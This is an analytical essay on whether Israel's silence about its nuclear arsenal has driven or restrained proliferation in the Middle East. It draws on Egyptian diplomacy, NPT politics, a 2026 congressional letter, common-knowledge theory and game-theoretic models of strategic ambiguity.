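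In 1974 Egypt and Iran, then ruled by the Shah, proposed a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East. The UN General Assembly approved their resolution by 128 votes to none, with only Israel and Burma abstaining. Mahmoud Karem, an Egyptian diplomat and disarmament specialist, traced the proposal to reports that Israel had armed nuclear weapons during the 1973 war. The resolution had no practical effect, and Israel submitted a draft of its own in 1980.

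For some years afterwards, Egyptian leaders gave the issue a low priority. Sadat signed the 1979 peace treaty without any nuclear concession from Israel, and Egypt ratified the NPT in February 1981 although Israel had not joined it. The Israeli journalist Samuel Segev reports that Hosni Mubarak, then vice-president, had opposed making peace unless Israel joined the NPT. As president, however, he largely ignored the subject for nine years. Terrill remarks that ratifying alone was an odd step for Sadat if the Israeli arsenal really worried him. The ratification suggests that Egypt could accept unequal obligations when it had other priorities, such as closer relations with the United States.

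On 8 April 1990, Mubarak proposed a wider zone, free of chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. Every state in the region would take part and accept verification. A few days earlier, Saddam Hussein had threatened to "make Israel eat fire" with chemical weapons if it acted against Iraq. The proposal let Egypt respond to the threat without singling out an Arab state, and it tied any Arab concession on chemical weapons to an Israeli one on nuclear weapons.

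Egypt soon acted on this link by refusing to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention, a worldwide ban, when it opened for signature in January 1993. It also urged other Arab states not to sign. Many Arabs saw chemical weapons as their only plausible near-term deterrent to an Israeli nuclear strike. Terrill thinks Egypt mostly wanted diplomatic leverage, while Syria wanted the deterrent itself. Israel signed the convention but announced in 1997 that it would not ratify it because the region had made too little progress on chemical disarmament.

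Egypt gave the nuclear imbalance as the reason for its refusal, which is some of the best evidence that the imbalance helped to keep other weapons in the region. When Syria later agreed to give up its chemical weapons, some critics demanded that Israel reciprocate by ratifying the convention or ending opacity, according to INSS's *Israel’s Nuclear Ambiguity, Arms Control Policy, and Iran*.

### The dispute over extending the NPT

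The NPT's members were due to decide in 1995, twenty-five years after it came into force, whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. The United States wanted an indefinite extension, which required at least 87 votes. Late in 1994, Egypt announced that it would not support one unless Israel signed the treaty.

In *President Mubarak's Visit and the Middle East Nuclear Debate* (Washington Institute, 1995), Shai Feldman described the bargaining on the eve of the conference. Some Egyptian officials hinted that Egypt might leave the NPT, while others suggested that it would settle for an Israeli promise to sign within a specific and reasonable time. Shimon Peres, by then foreign minister, reportedly offered to begin discussing a zone free of weapons of mass destruction about two years after a comprehensive peace that included Iraq and Iran. Once the zone existed, Israel would consider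 joining the treaty. The Egyptians wanted the discussions to start immediately.

American officials urged Israel to offer some statement of intent, pressed Egypt not to rally the Arab world behind its position, and lobbied Saudi Arabia and the Gulf states to stay out of the campaign. But Vice President Al Gore said publicly that the treaty's extension should not depend on other countries joining. In late March the Arab League's foreign ministers failed to adopt a common position, which left each government free to decide for itself. The conference then extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote. Egypt secured a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, but Israel had promised nothing. Terrill describes the outcome as a diplomatic defeat.

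Egypt remained in the treaty, and most Arab governments had been unwilling to confront Washington over Israel's exemption. If unequal obligations drive proliferation, they did so weakly here and may have served more as an excuse for it. Amre Moussa, Egypt's foreign minister, said in these years that nobody in the region could be blamed for acquiring nuclear know-how to protect himself while Israel's programme existed. Mubarak, however, repeatedly called a possible Iranian bomb a danger.

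### Nabil Fahmy's warning

Nabil Fahmy led the Egyptian delegation to regional arms-control talks in the 1990s and was later ambassador in Washington. His Cairo Review article *The Worst-Kept Secret* reviews the 2010 book of the same name, in which Cohen urged Israel to acknowledge its weapons.

Fahmy agrees with much of Cohen's criticism. He accepts that proper control of a nuclear programme requires openness and a separation of powers between regulators, military commanders and political leaders. But he is disappointed that Cohen overlooks the asymmetry between Israel's nuclear programme and treaty obligations and those of its neighbours, which Fahmy regards as a driving force of proliferation in the Middle East.

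Fahmy nevertheless rejects Cohen's remedy of acknowledging the arsenal. Cohen expected acknowledgement to improve Israel's international standing and offset some of the diplomatic damage from the stalled peace process, but Fahmy sees no evidence for this. He thinks an announcement would look like a more aggressive nuclear posture and confirm Israel's reputation for defying international norms. He expects that changed security conditions and political pressure would leave regional states "forced to react", and that proliferation would become harder to limit, in Iran and elsewhere. He would welcome openness only as part of disarmament. Israel could join the NPT without nuclear weapons, as South Africa did, or enter a nuclear-free zone with Iran and all the Arab states, in either case by a fixed deadline.

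The two positions are compatible, and the political pressure Fahmy expects is much like the pressure to respond that Evron describes. Fahmy's warning is more persuasive because he is an Egyptian who had spent years campaigning against the arsenal and had no reason to flatter Israeli policy.

However, Fahmy had an interest in discouraging an announcement, because it could have ended Egypt's hope of bringing a disarmed Israel into the NPT. He also doesn't name any government that would start a weapons programme, and by "react" he could mean anything from protesting at the United Nations to building a bomb.

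Fitzpatrick blames the arsenal for several nuclear programmes, but also thinks a declaration might force Arab states to respond. *Unraveling the Myth of Opacity* instead recommends that the United States press Israel to declare its weapons and sign the NPT. Israel could join only by disarming, so this is a proposal to remove the arsenal. It leaves open what would happen if Israel declared its weapons and kept them.

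### What silence adds to the provocation

Most of the harm these critics describe would have occurred with a declared arsenal too. This includes the harms cited in *Unraveling the Myth of Opacity*, which argues that Israel's undeclared weapons failed to prevent the 1973 war, gave Saddam Hussein an incentive to seek a bomb, led to the spread of chemical weapons and weakened the NPT.

Israel's silence could still have added to its neighbours' motive to arm, mainly by encouraging them to assume the worst. Cohen doubts that Israel produced battlefield nuclear weapons, but MERIP's analysis cites reports of nuclear artillery shells and of nuclear mines on the Golan Heights. The analysis also describes a growing Arab fear that Israel would use its arsenal as cover for conventional offensives. Merely admitting that the arsenal existed would not have settled either worry, because Arab commanders would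 still not have known how many weapons Israel had or how it planned to use them.

However, Egyptian leaders did not always assume the worst. Terrill reports that Nasser and Sadat publicly dismissed talk of Israeli bombs as false rumours or psychological warfare, and that Egyptians in the early 1960s were reluctant to admit that Israel was ahead in such an important technology. A retired Egyptian general told him that before the 1973 war some senior officers learned that their government believed Israel had nuclear weapons but would use them only if its existence was at stake. This was close to what Israeli planners had privately decided. The Egyptian Defence Ministry was embarrassed when Vanunu revealed in 1986 that the arsenal was much larger than outsiders had suspected, which suggests that it had not been assuming the worst.

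The double standard comes mainly from Israel's position outside the NPT. Many Arabs saw it in the mild Western response to Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's reactor. If Israel had declared its weapons and kept American support, the inequality would have become more obvious. Egypt's grievance supports Israeli disarmament but gives little reason for Israel to acknowledge its weapons.

Israel's silence about its arsenal did more damage to arms control. Cohen writes that opacity had taken the place of discussion and negotiation in the Middle East. Israeli leaders could endorse a nuclear-free Middle East while intending to keep the bomb, and did not have to explain the contradiction. Benjamin Netanyahu said in 1996 that the "lasting peace" on which disarmament depended could only be a peace among democracies. Ehud Barak, who succeeded him as prime minister, said that Israel would need its nuclear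 option indefinitely.

Israel's nuclear opacity hampered the multilateral talks on arms control and regional security, which began in 1992 as part of the Madrid peace process. The participants made early progress on maritime security, search and rescue, and exchanges of military data. Egypt insisted that the talks also cover Israel's nuclear weapons, and Israel refused to discuss them in substance. Egypt then blocked progress on the other subjects, and the full talks stopped meeting after December 1994. If Israel had declared its weapons, its leaders might have been just as unwilling to bargain over them, since they wanted peace first. But they would have found it harder to avoid saying what they might accept.

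At least one proposal would have let Israel negotiate limits on its arsenal without acknowledging that it existed. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush proposed that states in the region stop producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. In Cohen's version, inspectors would have monitored future production but not existing stocks, which would have put a ceiling on Israel's arsenal. Cohen thought this could preserve some of Israel's opacity, though he expected the public debate to weaken it. American officials kept the idea off the agenda of the regional talks because they considered it premature.

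Maoz's complaint about the lack of scrutiny also concerns secrecy directly, and it has independent support. Cohen found hardly any serious academic work on the subject in the late 1990s and wrote that Israeli scholars felt inhibited about discussing it. Even Ze'ev Schiff, a military journalist who admired the policy, proposed a law in 1998 to place checks on nuclear decisions. But poor oversight could have driven neighbours to arm only if Israeli officials built weapons that closer supervision would have prevented, and other governments learned of them and responded. Maoz says only that such weapons may have accelerated the nonconventional arms race.

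## The view that silence changed little because everyone knew

Israeli officials now hint at the arsenal by mentioning a "textile factory", their old cover story for Dimona. Benjamin Netanyahu alluded to it in a speech on 14 July 2026, according to the Wattan news agency's Arabic summary of a CNN report. Some people conclude that silence about such an open secret cannot have influenced anybody much.

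People who hold this view reason that a government decides whether to build a bomb based on what it believes its rivals have, along with its own money, allies and other enemies. It gets those beliefs mostly from its intelligence services and the foreign press. If Egypt or Iraq already believed that Israel had the bomb, an announcement would have added nothing to their calculations, and each would have made much the same decision about building its own. The Israelis whom Raz lists as favouring an open deterrent rely on a short version of this argument.

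The argument is stronger for later decades than for earlier ones. In early 1969 even American officials could not tell whether Israel had a finished weapon, and in 1986 the size of the arsenal embarrassed Egypt's Defence Ministry. An announcement in 1970 would therefore have told Arab governments something new, but by the 1990s it would have told them very little unless it included numbers or plans.

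Some governments sought nuclear weapons while Israel stayed silent, but that does not by itself show that silence changed little, because they might have worked harder after an announcement. Their motives are more useful evidence. In *How Israel's Nuclear Monopoly Affects Proliferation in the Middle East*, published by the Stimson Center in 2023, Mark Fitzpatrick argues that Saddam Hussein had Israel in mind when he began seeking nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but that rivalry with Iran became his main motive in the next decade. Iran's interest began with Iraq, and balancing Israel was at most a secondary motive. A government arming against a different enemy had little reason to care what Israel said about Dimona.

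### Three Israeli camps

Israelis have taken three positions on the bomb since the 1950s. Nuclear advocates want Israel to rely on its weapons openly. Sceptics want to limit or give up the weapons through a treaty or a regional nuclear-free zone. Pragmatists, who have run the policy since Levi Eshkol's time, want to keep the weapons and stay silent about them.

If everyone already knows that Israel has nuclear weapons, advocates can argue that declaring them would lose Israel little and strengthen its deterrent, while sceptics can argue that silence offers no protection against an arms race, so Israel has to negotiate over the weapons themselves. Pragmatists usually answer that the silence has worked, as Israel's National Security Council concluded in 2002 and a government committee under Dan Meridor concluded in 2006.

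Circumstances have also favoured the pragmatists. No other state in the region has acquired nuclear weapons, both major American parties have supported opacity, and there has been no general peace, the condition under which Israel has said it would discuss disarmament.

### Feldman's case for open deterrence

After the 1973 war Moshe Dayan, defence minister until 1974, called publicly for an open nuclear posture. He thought Israel could not afford to keep matching the Arab armies. He expected the result to be more stable than the existing imbalance in conventional forces, even if Arab states then built their own bombs. From the mid-1970s the historian Shlomo Aronson argued that a nuclear Middle East was inevitable and that Israel should prepare for it.

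In 1982 Shai Feldman proposed that Israel withdraw from the land it had captured in 1967 and declare its nuclear weapons to make up for the lost buffer. The land gave Israel's army room to absorb an invasion. A declared bomb was supposed to protect the narrower borders by convincing Arab leaders that invading would lead to their own destruction. An undeclared bomb would have been a poor substitute, because Israel would have needed to tell its neighbours which attacks it would answer with nuclear weapons, and to persuade its own citizens that the threat would work.

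Academics discussed the plan a good deal, but it won no real support in government. Yuval Ne'eman, a physicist and politician who had been involved in the nuclear programme from the start, rejected it. He doubted that Israel and the Arab states could reliably deter one another with nuclear weapons, and he thought Israel would need strong conventional forces whatever its borders were.

Dayan's and Aronson's support for disclosure is weak evidence that silence changed little. Dayan was prepared to live with Arab bombs, and Aronson expected them anyway, so neither thought a faster arms race was a decisive objection. They could support disclosure even if they expected Arab governments to react to it.

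### Beres and selective disclosure

Louis René Beres, who defended the arsenal against Maoz, has proposed a more limited change. He headed Project Daniel, a group of Israeli and American experts who reported to Ariel Sharon's government in 2003. They recommended that if a hostile state in the region acquired nuclear weapons, Israel should declare its arsenal and release enough detail to prove that its forces could survive a first strike and get through an enemy's defences.

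Beres's proposal fits the facts of an open secret better than Feldman's does. Iran's leaders already know that Israel has the bomb, but they may well doubt that enough of its weapons would survive an Iranian attack, which could tempt them to strike first. Selective disclosure would address that doubt while leaving most of the programme secret. The difficulty is that the governments of Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Turkey would hear the announcement too, and unlike Iran, they might not have a bomb by then.

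Raz, who wants to keep opacity even if Iran builds a bomb, also objects that open deterrence between Israel and Iran would be lopsided, since Israel presumably has many more weapons but is far too small to absorb a nuclear strike. Fear of an Iranian first strike could push Israel's leaders to launch as soon as they had warning of an attack. He expects that Israel would also be less free to use its conventional superiority, because any large operation might escalate. But most of these dangers would come from the Iranian bomb, and Israel would face them whether or not it had admitted to having its own.

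A March 2026 JURIST commentary discusses the more immediate possibility that Israel threatens Iran with nuclear war while Iran still has no bomb. Israel could not make such a threat publicly without giving up opacity.

### Cohen's case in *The Worst-Kept Secret*

Avner Cohen's 2010 book focuses mainly on the harm opacity does to Israelis. A Federation of American Scientists article on the book quotes him as saying that the old bargain "has outlived its usefulness". He thought it conflicted with democratic values at home and with growing international expectations of openness, and that Iran's progress would probably force Israel to be clearer.

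In *Wrestling With Nuclear Opacity*, a review for the Arms Control Association, Ramberg details Cohen's complaints. The Knesset never raises the nuclear programme for debate. The prime minister has ultimate responsibility for it and appoints its senior managers. The government has not disclosed who is authorised to use the weapons, under what doctrine, or how it prevents theft and unauthorised use. Cohen feared that a small, closed group would talk itself into mistakes, as Israeli leaders had before the 1973 war and in Lebanon in 2006.

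The reforms he proposed are milder than his criticism. He wanted a law that defined the powers of the Israel Atomic Energy Commission and the prime minister and provided for parliamentary supervision. He also wanted the state to punish publication only where it was nearly certain to harm the national interest. But he wrote that the law "need not require a formal end to amimut", and he doubted that Israelis would want reform while they felt besieged. He suggested that, as part of a deal to stop Iran, Israel consider a regional ban on enrichment plants, plutonium separation plants and the large reactors best suited to making bomb material. Such a ban would presumably have closed Dimona.

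Ramberg thinks Cohen undermined his own case by conceding how well opacity had served Israel. The policy had given it a deterrent, freedom to develop its weapons and American cooperation, with little diplomatic harm. This is a fair criticism if the only test is Israel's security. But Cohen mainly objected that the policy was undemocratic because Israeli citizens had no say in it, and that objection can stand even if the policy succeeded.

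Cohen is closest to the sceptics, though he does not demand that Israel disarm before there is peace, and he accepts only part of the claim that silence changed little. In 2008 he still thought opacity had probably moderated the region. He later held that silence was useful when Israel's nuclear status was uncertain but lost much of its purpose once the uncertainty had gone. The FAS article describes acknowledgement as an admission of what everyone already believes. It also quotes David Danieli of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, who repeated the non-introduction formula that autumn and said that Israel "neither adds to nor subtracts from this statement".

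### The letter from thirty House Democrats

American politicians avoided the subject for much longer than Israeli academics did. On 4 May 2026, thirty House Democrats led by Joaquin Castro of Texas raised it in a letter to Marco Rubio. Rostampour (2026), in *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons*, describes the letter as a rare congressional challenge to the policy. Cohen told The Washington Post that people had not dared to do such a thing before.

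According to the Post's report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also published as *Some House Democrats press Trump to break silence on Israel's nuclear arsenal* (2026), the House Democrats' main questions were how far Israel could enrich uranium, where it produced material for weapons, and whether it had told the United States what would lead it to use nuclear weapons in the war with Iran.

The lawmakers argued that Congress could not judge the risks of the war without this information. Iranian missiles had struck the towns of Dimona and Arad in March, and some Trump administration officials were also worried. They told the Post that Israel's threshold for nuclear use might be lower than Washington had assumed, and that they often discussed what Israel would do if missiles overwhelmed its air defences and killed an unusually large number of civilians. These officials did not doubt that the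 weapons existed, but they did not know Israel's plans for using them, which a bare admission would not have revealed.

The letter's signatories also argued that the United States could not develop a coherent non-proliferation policy for the Middle East while it kept silent about one party's weapons, according to a press release from Joaquin Castro's office, *Congressman Castro Leads Group of 30 Lawmakers in Demanding End to Ambiguity* (2026). They mentioned Iran's civil nuclear programme and Saudi Arabia's civil nuclear ambitions. The administration was fighting Iran partly to keep it from getting a bomb. It had also tentatively agreed to let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium without safeguards meant to prevent weapons development, according to a CNN report in a Carnegie Endowment news digest from July. In both cases American officials were fighting or negotiating over what a country might build,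 but could not publicly discuss the weapons its neighbour already had.

Officials can take Israel's arsenal into account in classified papers, and evidently do, so "coherent" is a little too strong. The stronger complaint is about credibility. Castro pointed out that American officials talk freely about the nuclear weapons of Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Russia, North Korea and China. An Iranian or Saudi diplomat can reasonably ask why Israel is different, and American diplomats have no public answer. Candor from Washington would not necessarily lead Saudi Arabia to settle for less, because the Saudis already know about Israel's weapons and have presumably allowed for them.

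The lawmakers recognised that disclosure could have legal consequences. *Rubio Refuses to Address Threat of Israel's Nuclear Weapons*, a news release by the activist Husseini, quotes them as noting that Congress had exempted India from non-proliferation laws and that presidents had issued waivers for Pakistan. It also quotes a 2020 article in which Archbishop Desmond Tutu wrote that American law bans economic and military aid to countries that acquire nuclear weapons. An official American statement could therefore put aid to Israel at risk even if it surprised nobody in the Middle East.

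### Rubio's answer

The State Department first replied in writing that it would "refer you to the Government of Israel", according to Castro's office, which called the response bizarre. Castro then questioned Rubio before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 3 June, and Rubio made his remark about what most of the world believes. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Rubio dodges Israel nuclear question, pushes for 'classified' setting* that Rubio also called non-acknowledgement "a feature of our foreign policy" and offered to answer more fully in a classified session.

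Rubio thus described the open secret accurately without confirming it. He said that most of the world believes Israel has the bomb, but avoided saying whether the American government believes it too. In March Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, had refused to comment when Castro asked him about Israel's nuclear capability.

American policy had not changed by November. Castro told CNN that the policy was outdated and had become reckless and dangerous, according to Wattan's account of the report (published in English as *60 years of denial about Israel's nuclear weapons program*, Egypt Independent, 2026). That week President Trump said the United States might end about $4 billion in military aid to Israel by the end of the year because Israel no longer needed it. If the aid ends, one legal reason for silence will matter less.

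Only a minority of Democrats signed the letter, so it does not show that Congress is about to abandon opacity. But in April a record forty Democratic senators had voted to block weapons transfers to Israel, and a Pew survey found that 80 per cent of Democrats viewed the country unfavourably, up from 53 per cent in 2022. Bipartisan support in Washington, which has helped the pragmatists, is less secure than it was.

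### The reply from opacity's defenders

Defenders of opacity agree that Israel's neighbours know about the bomb, but they think governments can ignore a bomb they know about more easily than one a rival has announced. An announcement would create the pressure to respond that Evron describes, because everyone would then know that everyone else knows about the bomb too.

Raz applies this reasoning to the simplest case, in which Israel says only that it has nuclear weapons. Such a statement would tell neighbouring governments almost nothing, yet he expects it to significantly spur nuclear programmes elsewhere in the region. Ramberg makes a similar claim about the past. He admits that several neighbours sought the bomb despite Israel's silence, but thinks that ending that silence would "arguably" have sped up their efforts and encouraged others. Neither offers evidence from inside a neighbouring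 government.

The effort that Israel and the United States put into keeping silent proves that official words matter to those two governments, though it is sometimes taken as proof that they matter more generally. Both governments would have reasons to stay silent even if no Arab government would ever build a bomb in response to an announcement. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told the Post that non-recognition lets Israel direct attention towards other countries' nuclear activities, and American officials have aid laws and an alliance to consider.

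### Evidence that would separate the two sides

The two sides disagree most clearly about how governments react to new information that comes without an admission. If governments act on what they believe, they should increase their efforts when they learn that a rival's arsenal is larger than they thought. Defenders of opacity expect a much stronger reaction to an admission.

Vanunu's disclosures came close to testing this, and the muted Arab reaction fits the view of opacity's defenders somewhat better. Records from the time would be stronger evidence if they showed that Arab leaders had considered a nuclear programme and decided they could do without one because Israel had still not admitted having nuclear weapons.

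The American statement that Castro wants would show the effect of an admission alone, without the technical proof that a nuclear test provides. Israel's arsenal would not change, and foreign intelligence services would learn almost nothing new about it. If Egypt or Saudi Arabia then began work towards a weapon, and its leaders told one another in private that the statement had left them no choice, that would be strong evidence against the claim that silence changed little. Egypt has protested at the United Nations for decades without any such announcement, so further protests there would not settle the matter. A Saudi decision during a war with Iran would be especially hard to interpret, because Saudi Arabia could be responding to Iran.

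## How silence could matter to rivals who already know

Defenders of opacity have to explain how an announcement could change what a government does without telling it anything new about the weapon. One explanation relies on a distinction that philosophers and game theorists make between a fact that each person knows and a fact that is common knowledge.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class of students who all know that their instructor will be late. Each student might think she is the only one who knows. If one of them says it aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge. Nobody learns anything about the instructor, but each student now knows that the others know, that they know she knows, and so on without end.

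A puzzle in the same article shows how this can change behaviour. At the end of a barbecue, two diners have sauce on their faces. They can see each other's faces but not their own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until everyone who is messy has wiped their face. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces, realised the sauce was on their own, and wiped it off. The other diner did not, so she must be messy too. Both wipe their faces at the second ring. The cook told them only what each could already see, but before he spoke, neither could have learned anything from the other's not moving.

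An Israeli announcement could have had a similar effect on Egypt. Without one, Egyptian officers who saw their president doing nothing about the Israeli bomb could suppose he doubted the reports. Nasser and Sadat encouraged this belief by dismissing the reports as rumours. After an announcement, everyone would have known that the president knew, and his inaction would have looked deliberate.

An Israeli announcement could also have made it easier for the Egyptian government's critics to act together. An officer or newspaper editor who demanded an Egyptian bomb in 1970 would have taken less of a risk if others had done the same, but he needed a reason to expect that they would. The economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher David Lewis argued that people in this position rely on common knowledge, because each person's choice depends on what they think the others expect. Foreign allies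 could also have judged Egypt by its response to an announcement, since a government that claimed to lead the Arab world would have had to answer or be seen not to.

This explanation is less convincing today. Newspapers all over the world print the same estimates of Israel's arsenal, and Marco Rubio has publicly told Congress that most of the world believes it exists. Strict common knowledge may be impossible, since it requires an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, but some theorists use looser definitions. By a looser definition, the Israeli bomb has probably been common knowledge for decades. An announcement would still give Arab politicians a definite event to respond to, from a source they could not dismiss. But if that matters, it is because publics and allies expect a government to answer an official statement, not because anyone would be better informed.

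### Secrets that rivals keep for each other

In *Secret Wars*, the political scientist Austin Carson (2018) examines similar behaviour in wartime, asking why states join foreign wars covertly and why rivals who find out often say nothing. His most striking case is the Korean War, in which the Soviet Union secretly sent between 40,000 and 70,000 people to fly combat missions and operate anti-aircraft defences. Soviet crews took part in every major air battle from late 1950 to the spring of 1953. American intelligence soon detected them, but according to the national-security site Lawfare, Washington kept the secret until it declassified a large set of intelligence papers half a century later.

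Carson argues that both governments stayed silent because they wanted to keep the war limited. If President Truman had announced that Soviet pilots were shooting down Americans, politicians and voters would have demanded retaliation, and Soviet leaders would then have faced similar demands at home. Silence spared both governments that pressure. Silence also let each government signal restraint to the other. The Hudson Institute's *Secret Wars*, a review of the book, explains that a government that intervenes covertly accepts a handicap, which suggests that it wants to keep the war small as well as win it. A rival that detects the intervention but does not exploit it gives the same impression and avoids committing itself to a confrontation.

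The part of Carson's theory closest to the Israeli case concerns interventions that the press has exposed but the government will not admit. Carson thinks that refusing to admit such an intervention still shows a wish to keep the war limited. One of his examples is American involvement in Afghanistan under President Reagan, which newspapers covered widely. In his reply to reviewers in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), he writes that such coverage reduces the benefits of secrecy but does not eliminate them. If he is right, a government's silence can have some effect even when everyone knows what it is not admitting.

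American officials applied similar reasoning to Israel in 1969. Kissinger worried that publicity would draw in the Soviet Union on the Arab side. But the Americans also thought that Moscow might not want to pay for an Arab effort to match Israel, according to Fox News' *Newly released documents show Nixon White House concerns about Israeli nukes*. They were certain the Arabs would make such an effort if the programme became known, so they concluded that the Soviets might "have an incentive not to know". If Moscow did not officially know about the Israeli bomb, it would not have to refuse its Arab clients a response to it. This was an American guess, and the documents do not show what Soviet leaders thought.

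Carson's theory requires both sides to prefer silence, so it fits Israel's neighbours less well than it fits Washington or Moscow. Nasser and Sadat seem to have preferred silence at times, but from the 1970s Egypt drew public attention to the arsenal by campaigning against it at the United Nations. Egypt publicised the arsenal for decades without building a bomb, which can support either side of the argument. Publicity may have put little pressure on Egypt's leaders, or the pressure may have stayed manageable because Israel never confirmed what Egypt was saying.

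Public anger can push a government at war into retaliating within days, but a nuclear weapons programme takes years and a great deal of money. Voters or officers who demand one after an Israeli announcement may lose interest long before it produces anything. However, a president can order a programme in an afternoon and may then find it embarrassing to cancel.

### Objections to Carson's theory

The three reviewers in the roundtable admired the book but also made criticisms that bear on the Israeli case. Dan Reiter asked why a public denial should matter at all when everyone knows the truth. He pointed out that governments use conventions, such as calling their soldiers "volunteers", to show that they want others to treat an intervention as covert, but that Carson does not explain why these conventions work. Defenders of opacity can likewise show that governments treat an admission as an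 important step, but they have more difficulty explaining why. Carson agreed that this needs more work and suggested experiments on how officials and the public react to open secrets.

John Schuessler counted 12 of Carson's 16 interventions as fitting the theory in both outcome and reasoning. But he thought the theory depended on moderate stakes. In his view, great powers fought these wars in secret because they could accept losing them. He did not expect the same restraint in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. By the same logic, a neighbour that saw the Israeli bomb as a threat to its survival would try to match it whether or not Israel said anything. Silence would have more influence on a government that disliked the bomb but could tolerate it.

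Jessica Weeks argued that secrecy can hurt the leader it is supposed to protect. A president who responds to a threat only in secret may look weak to voters who do not know what he is doing, and he risks a scandal if they find out. An Arab leader who knew about Dimona and did nothing faced a similar danger, since a rival could accuse him of hiding the threat. Weeks also noted that Carson thinks a government is more likely to keep a rival's secret when other governments are keeping it too, but does not explain why those others keep quiet. This omission matters in the Middle East because several Arab governments competed for prestige, and any of them could have gained by demanding a response to the Israeli bomb.

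Carson conceded that covert action can create a false impression of passivity, but replied that leaders sometimes reassure hawks with more visible measures, as President Johnson did by fighting openly in Vietnam while keeping operations in Laos secret. Egypt's diplomacy may have served a similar purpose by letting its leaders show that they were doing something. But Carson never claimed that his theory explains all secrecy in war. In *Secret Wars*, a review for the Naval War College, Shulsky (2019) notes that the theory covers only wars in which the outside powers hold back part of their strength. Applying it to a weapon kept in storage for sixty years is therefore an analogy.

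### Baliga and Sjöström's model

The well-known economic model in Baliga and Sjöström's *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008) appears to support opacity more directly. It shows mathematically that hiding military capabilities can reduce the spread of weapons. The paper's introduction mentions Israel and quotes a journalist who suggested that a more explicit Israeli policy could "encourage an arms race in the Middle East", but the model does not test that suggestion.

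The model has two players. One is a big power that everyone knows has advanced weapons. The other is a small power that starts without them. The big power's leader may be a dove, who never attacks, a hawk, who attacks whether or not the small power has weapons, or an opportunist, who attacks only if it has none. The small power's leader is usually normal, but there is a small chance that he is what the economists call "crazy", meaning that he might, for example, share his weapons with terrorists. Each leader knows his own type but not the other's. They then move in this order:

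1. The big power sends a tough or a conciliatory message, which costs it nothing.
2. The small power decides whether to invest in weapons. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability σ.
3. If it invested, the small power learns in private whether it succeeded.
4. It decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes.
5. The big power decides whether to attack.

An unarmed small power loses α if it is attacked, and having weapons reduces that loss by γ. If the big power cannot tell whether the weapons exist, it attacks with the same probability, p, either way. Investing then reduces the small power's expected loss by σγp, so it is worthwhile only if p is greater than k/(σγ). If inspectors reveal everything, the weapons are worth more, because they also deter opportunists from attacking.

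An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the big power's leader has a 40 per cent chance of being a dove, a 50 per cent chance of being an opportunist and a 10 per cent chance of being a hawk. If attacked, the small power loses 10 if it is unarmed and 5 if it is armed. Under full inspection, opportunists and hawks attack an unarmed small power, so its expected loss is 6. Only hawks attack an armed one, so a finished weapon reduces the expected loss by 5.5, to 0.5. Without inspections, suppose hawks and the keener opportunists attack, giving a 30 per cent chance of attack whether or not the small power is armed. A finished weapon then reduces the expected loss by only 1.5. If the average cost of producing a finished weapon, including failed attempts, is also 1.5, the small power will always invest under inspection but will be indifferent without it.

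The small power already gets some protection from the big power's doubt about whether it is armed. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt". It works only if the small power sometimes does invest in weapons, since otherwise opportunists would have much less to fear. An armed small power also has a reason to keep quiet. A crazy leader values weapons more than a normal one and so gains more by scaring off an attack. The big power may therefore conclude that any leader who reveals his weapons is crazy, and attack for that reason.

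The drawback of this protection is that some opportunists will attack a small power that turns out to be armed. Ambiguity also doesn't change a normal leader's decision to invest if weapons are expensive enough that he won't invest even under full inspection, or cheap enough that he will invest under either arrangement. At some costs in between, every type of big-power leader is better off with ambiguity, but at others, opportunists prefer to demand inspections, even though the demand makes the small power more likely to arm. Baliga and Sjöström compare this tough message to a demand that a country sign the NPT.

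The model therefore explains why the silent state arms, but not how its neighbours respond. If Israel is the small power, then under the model doubt might have made a real bomb less necessary, but Israel built one anyway. If Israel is the big power and Iraq the small one, the relevant silence is Iraq's, because the model assumes everyone already knows about the big power's weapons. Baliga and Sjöström's main example is Saddam Hussein, who had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s. He refused to remove all doubt because he thought the truth would encourage his enemies to attack.

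Their model makes two simplifications that matter especially for opacity. It leaves out the prestige that a country gains from publicly known weapons, although much of the pressure to respond is about prestige. It also lets the big power react to its doubts only by attacking. A real neighbour that feared a hidden arsenal could build its own weapons instead, so the doubt that protects the small power in the model could start an arms race.

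A later model in the Journal of Theoretical Politics, *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, adds a second enemy. One enemy is tempted to attack if the country is weak, and the other wants to strike before it becomes strong. Israel was in a similar position in the 1960s, when it needed to deter Arab armies without provoking an attack on Dimona. In the model, whether staying ambiguous makes sense depends on how hawkish the enemies are and how good their intelligence is. This model is also about avoiding attack, and doesn't address whether a neighbour would build a bomb.

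### An illustrative calculation

A simpler calculation, based on states' motives, can show when an announcement would change a neighbour's decision. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) begins with the claim, which it traces to Thucydides and Hobbes, that states go to war for gain, safety or reputation. Safety and reputation are also reasons to build a bomb, and Israel's silence could affect them in opposite ways.

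Let B be the security a neighbour would gain by building a bomb, given what it knows about Israel's arsenal, and C the combined drawbacks of building one, including sanctions and the risk of an Israeli attack. H is the humiliation its government would suffer if it did not respond to a declared Israeli bomb. F is the extra fear the neighbour feels because Israel's silence leads it to assume the worst. The neighbour builds a bomb in response to a declared arsenal if B + H is greater than C, and in response to an undeclared one if B + F is greater than C.

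The numbers in the table are invented, and C is 10 throughout.

| B | H | F | Declared arsenal (B + H) | Undeclared arsenal (B + F) | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 12, builds | 8, does not build | Prevents a bomb |
| 7 | 1 | 5 | 8, does not build | 12, builds | Causes a bomb |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 17, builds | 13, builds | None |
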